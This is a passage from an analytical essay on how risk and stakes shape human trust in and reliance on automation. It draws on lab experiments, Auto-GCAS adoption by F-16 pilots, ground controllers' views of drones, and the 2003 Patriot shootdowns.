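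Satterfield concluded that training should account for situational factors such as risk, to combat complacency and help operators trust automation appropriately. A crew that trains only with automation that never fails has little reason to watch it closely. But if it fails far more often in training than it would in service, the crew may learn to intervene when they should leave it alone.

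## Simulated danger: costlier errors, virtual reality and decisions to kill

The George Mason participants took more work away from the machine when they could lose more money. Other researchers have increased the penalty for mistakes, threatened participants with extra work, put them on a virtual ledge or asked them to decide whether to kill imaginary people. Nobody could get hurt in any of these experiments. In some, people checked the machine more as the danger grew, while in others they treated it much as before. In two experiments, a robot gave random answers, and people still reversed most of the decisions it disputed.

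### When a wrong choice costs more

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had participants choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission. A decision aid recommended a vehicle but was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the risk by making mistakes on high-risk missions cost participants more money. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each check also cost money.

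On high-risk missions, participants checked more often and were more likely to reject the advice when it was wrong. They also reported a higher workload, which Loft and colleagues thought acceptable given the better decisions. The experiment is good evidence that stakes change reliance, but not that they change trust, because checking was worthwhile only when an error would have serious consequences.

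Loft and colleagues also varied the aid's transparency, or how much of its reasoning it displayed. Participants with the more transparent aid checked it less and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions, but they were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues considered this a benefit because people saved time without losing accuracy. A commander might still worry that the crew was checking the aid less when it was just as likely to be wrong.

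A later experiment from the same research group did not find the effect of risk. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave 73 students 150 missions and an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. The screen labelled each mission "Low" in blue or "High" in red, and students knew that mistakes on high-risk missions would reduce their bonus more. The risk level had no detectable effect on how well they accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, or on how long they took.

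In one part of the experiment, the students could ask for the aid's full reasoning at no charge. They did so on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult. The money may have been too little to notice, since a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars is at most 20 cents a mission. Tatasciore and colleagues asked the students to rate each mission's difficulty but not how risky it felt, so the red label may have meant very little to them. The trust ratings could not reveal an effect of risk either, because the students gave them after blocks that mixed both kinds of mission.

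### The threat of doing it again

Researchers can also threaten to waste participants' time. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people carried out a flight task while responding to an alarm system that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. The high-risk group believed they would have to stay longer, without extra compensation, if they did badly.

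The rate of false alarms affected whether participants acted on an alarm, and the rate of missed events affected whether they relied on the system when it was silent. Chancey and Handley then tested whether false alarms changed behaviour because they changed participants' trust. The components of trust they measured, such as participants' view of what the system was for, linked false alarms to behaviour only in the high-risk group.

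This is some of the most direct support for Miller's requirement that participants have something to lose, but it is far from conclusive. A link that is statistically detectable in only one of two groups may be almost as strong in the other. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) also found no sign that an alarm's reliability affected obedience through trust, even though they paid participants according to performance.

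Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high‑workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, used a similar threat with forty participants in a simple flight simulator. They told half the participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly, but never carried out the threat. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching four engine gauges, helped by a warning light. Of every 20 warnings, 14 were real and 6 were false.

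The warned participants believed the threat, rating the risk at 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, against 30 in the other group. Yet the threat had no clear overall effect on trust, on errors or on how long people watched the gauges. It made a difference only in combination with the target's speed in the joystick task. When the target drifted faster, the warned participants rated the light's performance slightly higher than at the slow speed (48.5 against 45.2), while the others rated it slightly lower (42.8 against 46.3).

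Sato and colleagues concluded that people trust automation more when they are busy and at risk. Differences of three or four points are weak evidence for this, especially as participants rated the two versions of the joystick task as about equally demanding. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because the light was equally unreliable in every condition. The warned participants may have trusted the light more simply because they needed it more.

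### Seventy metres up

In 2022, psychologists at Humboldt University in Berlin reported an experiment that used a more physical danger. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and played an operator who repairs transmitter masts on another planet. For each repair, they rode a capsule up the mast, identified the atmospheric condition, coated a ramp with a protective alloy to suit it and walked out along the ramp. If they chose the wrong alloy, the ramp cracked, and unless they hurried back, they fell for a second and a half. The scene faded to white before they hit the ground. Each participant worked at two heights, half a metre and 70 metres.

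Each participant used one of two aids. The first narrowed the six harmful conditions to three, so its users had to read the instruments to finish the diagnosis. The second named the condition and gave the recipe for the alloy, so its users could skip the instruments. Both aids were always right, but the researchers told participants only that their aid was very reliable and that they should always verify it.

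Participants rated the walk as riskier at 70 metres than at half a metre on two separate measures, but height made no difference to how much they said they trusted the aid. Those using the second aid, which gave the exact diagnosis, nevertheless read more of the instruments at 70 metres and took about 43 seconds over each repair, compared with 39 at half a metre. Users of the first aid read about the same number of instruments at both heights.

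This result is clearer than the one from the drone game with participants' own money, because the same people worked at both levels of risk and rated both the risk and their trust. They became more cautious, though they trusted the machine as much as before. Danger didn't make them fully careful, since even at 70 metres those with the exact diagnosis checked less than those with the partial one. The averages also understate the heaviest reliance, because the researchers excluded three people who had never checked the aid.

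*To (Dis)agree with Automation* (Onnasch, Hösterey and Fahrner, 2023) used the same two heights to compare automation that acted unless the participant vetoed it with automation that acted only if the participant agreed (levels 6 and 5 of the scale Sheridan originated). The researchers expected people with a veto to check more, reasoning that people want good grounds for overruling a machine. Participants monitored the automation more at 70 metres, but the kind of automation made no overall difference.

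People feel less at risk from simulated danger as they repeat a task. In the first Berlin experiment, the sense of risk fell between the first block of repairs and the last, mostly at 70 metres, where it had started higher. Users of the exact diagnosis also read fewer instruments as the experiment went on, though the decline was much smaller at 70 metres. *The psychology of escalating risk* describes a similar pattern in a task without automation. In its main experiment, 160 people walked along a virtual plank in mid-air. As they repeated the walk, their emotional responses faded and they took bigger risks, and those whose emotions faded most increased their risks fastest.

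### A partner who could let you fall

Players in a game built at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory depended on a teammate who could save himself at their expense, whereas participants on the Berlin ramp depended on a diagnosis. *ESCAPE with PARTNER* (Marble, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes four virtual rooms from which two players had to escape together within seven minutes. In one puzzle, the first player jumps between high platforms that stay in place only while the second stands on a lever. Acid slowly rises around the second player, who can jump to safety but would let the first fall by doing so. "Death" in the game was usually a fast virtual drop, which was mildly unpleasant but harmless.

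The players were 28 members of the laboratory's staff who enjoyed video games. Each played two rooms with a human colleague and two with a software bot, and neither partner could speak or write. Marble and colleagues reasoned that people would choose the partner they trusted more when more was at stake, so they asked players for their preference at three points. Before the first room, half the players wanted the human. After two rooms, about 68 per cent did. At the end, roughly 90 per cent chose the human for a tie-breaker for first place.

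The players' answers to the tie-breaker are weak evidence that people want a human partner when the outcome matters. The players generally couldn't tell which partner they had just had, and some thought they had played at least three rooms with the bot. In the two easier rooms, they scored higher when they believed their partner was the bot. Their preference for a human can hardly have been based on the human's observed performance. The tie-breaker was also hypothetical, and it came after a third room that only one player escaped, so frustration may have influenced the answers. Marble and colleagues called the results preliminary.

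The game's design is more useful than its data. A partner could really let players down, and they would feel it in their stomachs. But every room was dangerous, so to find out how vulnerability affects trust, the researchers would need a version of the same room with a low platform and no acid.

### Whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to make simulated decisions about whether to kill. The team included Alan Wagner, who had earlier tested whether people would follow a robot in a smoke-filled corridor. In the first experiment, 135 students sat with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. In the second, 423 people took part online.

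Participants controlled an armed drone on 12 missions. On each one, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds apiece, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or allies and rated their confidence. The robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again. Finally, they fired a missile or withdrew. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

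The robot did not process the images, although it had introduced itself as a fallible partner programmed to analyse such pictures. It disagreed on half the missions regardless of the truth.

| | Students (135) | Online participants (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
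| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the initial answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to the missions where the robot disagreed. Since participants almost never changed an answer the robot agreed with, the fall over all 12 missions was roughly half as large.

The robot's physical form made little difference to how often people deferred to it. The students deferred to the projection about as often as to the physical robot. Online, a humanoid changed people's minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements, a talking machine with no face in 68.9 per cent, and a machine that showed its verdict in a text box in 65.1 per cent.

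Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the killing feel serious. Before the missions, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing would not protect the innocent. Participants who fired saw the site explode. Participants said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously, and their behaviour gives some support to this, because they were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. But taking the task seriously did not make them vulnerable, because they received course credit or $4.50 and the people they might kill did not exist.

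The robot deserved no trust, so the researchers were in one sense right to call what happened "overtrust", but it is less clear that the participants were foolish. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who believes her adviser is better than she is, and has no other information, should defer whenever they disagree. Holbrook and colleagues suggested that people might have inferred from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty. But a participant who thought she was only guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with her half the time.

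The students also followed the robot without being convinced by it. Those who changed their answers were 49 per cent confident before the robot spoke and 48 per cent confident afterwards, so they seem to have been giving up a weak opinion more than showing faith in the machine. But those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests that trust in its competence played some part. They gave those ratings after the missions, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

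### Later tests of lethal advice

Holbrook and colleagues published their results in 2024, before the current generation of AI. Their robot contained no targeting AI. The experiments measured what people assume about a machine whose accuracy they can't see. Those assumptions may have changed as people have gained more experience of what AI does well and badly.

Holbrook's laboratory has moved on to simulated shootings and virtual fires with heat, smoke and the smell of burning. In one study, more than half the participants delayed their escape because a robot told them to stay, according to *How I AI*, an article from Holbrook's university, UC Merced. In the laboratory's tests, people also obeyed robots with a human shape clearly more often than machine-like ones, although the robots' appearance had barely mattered in the drone task.

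In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people online to imagine themselves as military operators looking for security risks or, in a milder setting, as moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant watched an AI classify 14 images, with at most one false alarm. Trust depended on how serious the error was and when it came, and the order of the images influenced people especially in the social media setting. However, participants only rated their trust and never had to act on the AI's classifications. They earned the same hourly rate whatever they answered, so the imagined military role exposed them to no loss.

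The study "Black Box Warfare" points in the opposite direction from Holbrook's. According to Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt an AI system that a military had used to select targets and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's output reduced this aversion. Like the students, the personnel were deciding about imaginary strikes, but they belonged to an organisation that carries out real ones.

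The two results may conflict less than they seem. Holbrook's participants had to doubt their own memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. They also believed that innocent people would die if they held fire. Someone who rejects a recommended strike because it would kill too many bystanders may be quite sure of her reason, and may see refusal as the safe choice.

### Why the results differ

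The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest explanations but can't prove any of them.

| Experiment | Sign that participants noticed the risk | How they could check the machine | Effect of higher risk on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loft and colleagues | Higher workload on risky missions | Calculator, for a fee | More checking, and better rejection of wrong advice |
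| Tatasciore and colleagues | None reported | Working it out within 24 seconds | None found |
| Sato and colleagues | Higher ratings of risk | Looking at the gauges | None found |
| Berlin ramp, exact diagnosis | Higher ratings of risk | Reading the instruments | More checking |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Said they took the task seriously | No way to check | Not tested |

The last row resolves part of the puzzle. Holbrook and colleagues showed everyone the same pictures of dead and endangered civilians, so they did not test whether the gravity of the decision increased deference. People might have reversed themselves just as often if the symbols had stood for cats and dogs. The results show only that a frightening story doesn't prevent deference.

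Disbelief in the danger can explain only some of the null results. It may well be why the students ignored the red labels, but Sato's participants rated the risk much higher and still used the warning light in the same way.

The type of automation is a better explanation there. Sato's light warned that something was wrong but didn't identify the faulty gauge, so participants had to look for it after every warning. The first Berlin aid left three possible conditions, so its users also had to read the instruments, and their checking didn't change with height either. Greater danger can make people more careful only if the machine lets them be careless. The second Berlin aid did, because its users could skip a step and still finish the job. Whether the person has to approve or veto an action seems to matter less, judging by Onnasch and colleagues' experiment.

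People also need some way to check. Suppose an operator thinks that she has a 55 per cent chance of being right about a building and that the robot, judging independently, is right 70 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the chance that the robot is the one who is right is

(0.70 × 0.45) ÷ (0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55) = 0.66.

If killing an ally and sparing an enemy are equally bad, she should follow the robot, however bad both errors are. The stakes can change her choice only if she has a third option, such as sending the drone round for a second look. Like Beth's telephone call to the next post, a second look is worthwhile if a mistake would be bad enough. Loft's participants and those on the Berlin ramp had a way to check, whereas Holbrook's had to choose between the robot's answer and their own.

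Even so, risk does not always make a difference when people can check. It made none to Tatasciore's students, who could work out the best vehicle from figures on the screen. Checking took mental effort under a time limit, and the students may have felt they were already doing what they could.

When people can't check a machine's advice, their confidence in themselves matters more. The students who kept their answers when Holbrook's robot disagreed began with average confidence of 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed theirs. This fits John Lee's finding at the simulated dairy that operators weigh trust against self-confidence. Lower confidence may also explain why Johnson's higher-stakes group accepted more wrong advice. The Berlin researchers, by contrast, sent home seven people who couldn't do the task properly, so everyone who stayed could rely on their own skill.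 But no experiment here varied confidence directly. A blurred memory of a photograph lowers a person's confidence and also gives her a good reason to accept help, so confidence itself may not explain the difference.

Trust ratings explain little of the pattern. They were the same at both heights in Berlin and changed only slightly in Sato's simulator. Lyons and Stokes found that people relied more on a machine when the threat of attack was higher, but, as Pearson (2016) pointed out, they did not measure trust.

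## Fighter pilots and ground controllers with lives at stake

In the simulations, participants who made a bad decision lost some money or had a virtual fall. Researchers have also studied trust where mistakes can kill. F-16 pilots, who could die by flying into a mountainside, judged whether to trust a computer that takes the controls just before a crash. Soldiers who direct air strikes, and who could kill the people beside them by directing one onto the wrong hill, judged whether to trust uncrewed aircraft.

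### A computer that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is meant to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, or passed out from the force of a tight turn. Earlier systems gave a warning and relied on the pilot to act. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explained that this wasn't enough because warning systems are prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

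Auto-GCAS stores a map of the terrain and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a hard recovery at that moment. When that path would barely clear the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings and pulls up at 5 G, then returns control to the pilot. As that moment approaches, two arrowheads (chevrons) on the pilot's display move toward each other. The pilot can switch the system off and, according to Defence Blog, can also override it.

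An unconscious pilot can't decide whether to trust the computer. She has to make that decision earlier, by leaving it on.

The system must act late enough not to annoy a pilot who is flying low on purpose. To find out how late, researchers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. These flights produced the "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer call an automatic recovery premature and the last moment when the aircraft's strongest recovery would still clear the ground. For example, if pilots object to any recovery that begins more than two seconds before that last moment, the budget is two seconds. A recovery that began three seconds before the last moment would annoy them, and one that began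 half a second after it would be too late to clear the ground.

Earlier designs had used height above the ground instead of time. An aircraft 600 metres up and descending at 10 metres a second has a minute before it reaches the ground, while one diving at 300 metres a second from the same height has two seconds. A trigger set at 600 metres would interrupt the first pilot unnecessarily and come too late for the second.

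### Why avoiding a crash comes third

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, to avoid interfering with the mission, and to avoid collisions with the ground. Putting collision avoidance last seems strange, because it is the system's whole purpose.

Crashes, like hostile aircraft, are rare, so needless interventions can easily outnumber useful ones. If the system could prevent a crash on one low flight in 100,000 but intervened needlessly on one in 1,000, pilots would experience 100 needless interventions for every crash prevented. Unlike a false alarm, a sudden pull-up close to another aircraft or during an attack could itself kill someone.

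Another reason is that pilots can switch the system off. Auto-GCAS was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes of this kind in the historical record. If half the pilots switched it off, it would prevent at most 49 per cent, and a cruder system that prevented 60 per cent and that everyone left on would save more lives.

The Air Force had been developing the system since 1983 or earlier. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on air safety, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite the lives the system might save. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, said in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots initially didn't like a technology that takes full control of their aircraft.

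According to Air Combat Command, 103 test flights ending in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2 per cent. But real emergencies may differ from planned tests, and the number of successful recoveries doesn't measure how often the system will interrupt a pilot for no reason.

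Lyons and colleagues surveyed test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and interviewed 15 of them. The absence of false alarms increased their trust the most. They also valued the system's reliability, which they had seen for themselves, and the chevrons, which provide what Sheridan called explication of intent. They liked the recovery maneuver because pilots already learn to fly it. This is close to Sheridan's "familiarity," though he meant experience with the automation itself. These 15 pilots had an unusual amount of experience with the system, so their trust is weak evidence of how a pilot in an ordinary squadron would feel about having it in her aircraft.

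Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots would trust Auto-GCAS too much. A pilot who believes it will always save her might fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground she can go. The design assumes that pilots will fly just as they did before they had the system.

### Three years of F-16 pilots

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014 and had it on more than 600 by 2016. Researchers followed its reception from 2015 to 2018. The bases they planned to visit first included Aviano in Italy and Osan and Kunsan in South Korea, according to Lachance (2015) in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*. In interviews, the researchers asked pilots how their opinions of the system had formed and changed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it, and whether it had changed how they flew.

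*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarised the results for each year. The last row of the table gives the approximate share of pilots whose aircraft had performed an automatic recovery.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
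| Had experienced an activation | 10% | 20% | 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were often confused by it. Early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off, while others turned it off only for formation flying and for battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another's aircraft to inspect it. Turning it off in those situations may have been sensible, because a pilot a few metres below another aircraft has good reason not to want a sudden 5 G pull-up, even if she trusts the system elsewhere. Lee and See called this kind of distinction specificity. Where a unit had a policy of flying with the system off, researchers cannot infer an individual pilot's trust from whether it was on.

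*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported from the first year's interviews that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately, with a healthy scepticism. Their habit of blaming faults on hardware influenced how their trust developed. This influence is reasonable if the faulty part is easy to replace, but a pilot heading for the ground needs both the hardware and the software to work.

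By the second year, the system's performance was the main influence on trust. Pilots also complained about a kind of needless intervention they had not seen before. By the third year a fix was on its way, and Lyons noted that pilots could at least understand and predict these interventions and do something about them.

Training helped too. Instructors had pilots use a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, in which the pilot starts the automatic recovery. This partly solves a problem Gao and Lee described, that people can judge some machines only by using them. Few pilots will ever need Auto-GCAS, and they don't want an emergency to be their first experience of it. The pilot-activated version lets them feel the recovery at a safe height, although it doesn't show them whether the computer will detect the ground.

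The field study is good evidence that trust grew, but weaker evidence of why. Over the same three years, pilots heard about saves, learned more about the system and received new training, while the system received technical fixes. The study had no comparison group of pilots who lacked one of these. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half, and if those who disliked the system stopped answering, trust would seem to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. AFRL had helped create the system it was studying and used the results to improve it.

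Even so, the order of events matters for Sheridan's claim, because the Air Force installed the system on hundreds of aircraft while pilots' trust was moderate at best, and high trust came afterwards. The system could save pilots who didn't fully trust it, as long as they left it on. The units that switched it off show how distrust could still have made it useless.

### What pilots learned from saves

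Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation. Much of their trust must therefore have come from what they had heard, seen or learned in training. In the first year, an early save strongly increased trust, and the test pilots' reputation also helped. In the second year, pilots could watch a video of a student pilot's rescue, which Lyons called the tipping point. By the third year, the video had become "kind of legendary", and the rescue of a student and instructor had "sealed the deal".

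The video probably shows a May 2016 incident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. That August, he and his instructor met the engineers and test pilots at Edwards. According to Air Force Reserve Command, they met in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot who died with a photographer in 2001 when their jet, which did not have the system, flew into the ground.

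A rescue like this is unusually clear evidence that the system prevented a crash, because nearly everyone who watches the video can agree that the unconscious pilot would not have pulled up. But saves alone can't show how reliable a system is. A pilot who hears about four saves, but not about any failures, can't tell whether the system worked in four emergencies out of four or four out of eight. A vivid video may therefore raise trust beyond what the evidence supports, even if the system deserves that trust.

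AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That is one more of each than an earlier AFRL count, whose latest save was in July 2020, so the page may leave out recent cases. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

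Overtrust remains a concern. Ho and colleagues had not expected to find that the chevrons might change how pilots flew on operations. By the third year, according to Lyons, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving towards a ground target to fire the aircraft's gun). Lyons listed this as a sign of acceptance. The chevrons may make strafing safer by showing a pilot focused on her target that the ground is close. They may also lead her to dive lower than she otherwise would, which is the danger Lyons and colleagues had described.

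### Controllers and the aircraft overhead

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, often within sight of the enemy, and the joint fires observers who help them. In close air support, the target is near friendly troops, so a misplaced bomb can kill the people who requested it.

Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed American personnel who do this work. They found that troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, and preferred crewed aircraft for close air support, where an error could kill their own side.

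These drones are remotely piloted. A Reaper's crew flies it from a ground station, perhaps on another continent. A controller who distrusts the drone may doubt the aircraft, the video link or the crew, so the findings apply only indirectly to autonomous systems, such as the more independent uncrewed combat aircraft now in military exercises.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguished confidence, "the belief that unmanned aircraft can effectively complete a mission", from trust, "the willingness to use an unmanned aircraft to complete a mission", as quoted in a reply in War on the Rocks. Under these definitions, a controller can think a drone would probably hit the target and still want a jet. But Lee and See treated trust as an attitude that only influences willingness to use a system, not as the willingness itself. Macdonald and Schneider's survey can't test whether trust is needed for use,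 because their definition makes it almost automatically true that troops who don't trust drones will be unwilling to use them.

The survey scenarios were also hypothetical, even for respondents who had faced similar situations in combat. Someone who has called in a strike under fire knows what can go wrong far better than a student at a simulator, so her answer is better informed, but no lives depend on it. In a real firefight, she might accept whichever aircraft was overhead because waiting for a crewed one could be worse. Her answer is evidence of perceived trust, but not necessarily of the trust she would demonstrate under fire.

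### Skin in the game

Macdonald and Schneider's explanation was that respondents wanted "pilots with skin in the game". This is about what the trusted person can lose, whereas most research on stakes is about what the person who trusts can lose. That makes their explanation closer to Barber's fiduciary responsibility than to competence.

A pilot overhead risks being shot down, but bombing the wrong hill puts her in no more danger than it would a drone crew. Danger might even make her worse at the job by giving her a reason to hurry. Her presence does show that she is willing to accept some risk to help the people below, and controllers may take that as a sign that she will also be careful with their lives.

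Writers in War on the Rocks replied from their own experience that drone crews care about close air support more than any other mission, because they watch and hear their comrades under attack and react emotionally and physically. They said that controllers who worked with these crews came to trust both the crews and the aircraft, and to see the crews as human beings, which Macdonald and Schneider's interviewees had found hard. If they are right, controllers may distrust drones because they have had little contact with the crews, rather than because the crews are not in danger. Such experience is weaker evidence than a survey, however, since the controllers who worked most with drones may have been those who minded them least.

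Controllers may also have preferred crewed aircraft simply because those aircraft could do more. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply from a Washington think tank, accepted that the research had identified important limitations of the drones of the time. To isolate the effect of the pilot's personal risk, a survey would have to offer crewed and uncrewed aircraft with the same sensors, weapons and record.

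CNAS disagreed more sharply about policy. Macdonald and Schneider had written that better drones would not solve the problem and that policymakers should re-examine their commitment to an unmanned future. CNAS replied that troops would learn to trust drones.

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) states that drones had become an accepted tool of US military policy over the previous 15 years. In a later discussion at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said that the main reason the US military buys some crewed or uncrewed technologies over others is service identity, meaning how the Army, Navy and Air Force each see themselves and how they think future wars should be fought. If she is right, controllers' distrust may affect which aircraft they ask for but have little influence on which ones the military buys.

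### Would controllers come round as the pilots did?

The pilots' change of mind gives CNAS's prediction some support, but the two groups were in different positions.

| | F-16 pilots and Auto-GCAS | Ground controllers and drones |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | The pilot | The controller and nearby troops, but not the drone's crew |
| What takes the action | A computer | A remote crew |
| How to refuse | Switch it off, or override it | Ask for another aircraft, or withhold permission to fire |
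| What success looks like | A pilot who would have died lands safely | A strike that a crewed aircraft might also have carried out |

The pilot has more to gain from the machine than the controller does. It can save her life, though she risks an unwanted pull-up. A drone mainly protects the crew who would otherwise have been in the aircraft, while the controller carries the risk of a mistake. The controller may therefore have less reason to welcome the drone, even if she and the pilot would judge a machine's reliability in the same way.

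A pilot can switch off Auto-GCAS on a calm day and still fly her mission, but a controller can turn down a drone only if something else is available. She has less choice the more urgently her unit needs help, so her use of a drone in an emergency would be poor evidence that she trusts it.

The benefit of a drone is also harder to see. The video of the unconscious student shows what the computer prevented, whereas a successful drone strike doesn't show that a crewed aircraft would have missed or arrived too late. After many successful strikes, controllers might well gain confidence in drones, in Macdonald and Schneider's sense. But if controllers want someone overhead who shares their danger, a record of accurate strikes won't meet that need.

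## Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS over three years, as they heard about rescues and learned how the system behaved. Air-defence crews at war have as much to lose, but they may get little evidence about their system before they need it. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. In all these cases, the crews believed they were under attack.

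### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Its computer classifies each radar track by how the object flies and whether it answers an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF), then shows operators the result as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

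John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

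When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war and kept using automatic mode, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the second Tornado began its descent. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They got no reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

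The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded those codes. (A complete power failure might have silenced that reply too.)

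The crew could not easily ask anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Their best check was to wait, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the target had really been a missile.

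The stakes therefore favoured firing. Suppose an anti-radiation missile would kill ten soldiers at the battery, and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. If the chance that the missile is real is *p*, holding fire leads to 10*p* deaths on average and firing leads to 2(1 − *p*). Firing means fewer deaths on average whenever *p* is above one in six, so a crew could have serious doubts about the computer and still fire.

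### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare the launchers. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared the supposed target, it turned on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Nathan White, who, as The Register (2004) reported, was returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*.

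An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18.

The commanders had begun to distrust the system and had added a check before this second death, so it is hard to blame the death on too much trust at the moment of firing. The check failed because the tactical director understood "ready" to mean "prepare", when it actually allowed the computer to fire.

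### Training crews to trust

The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but gave little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005) also found that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the system's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged enemy missiles 9 times, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

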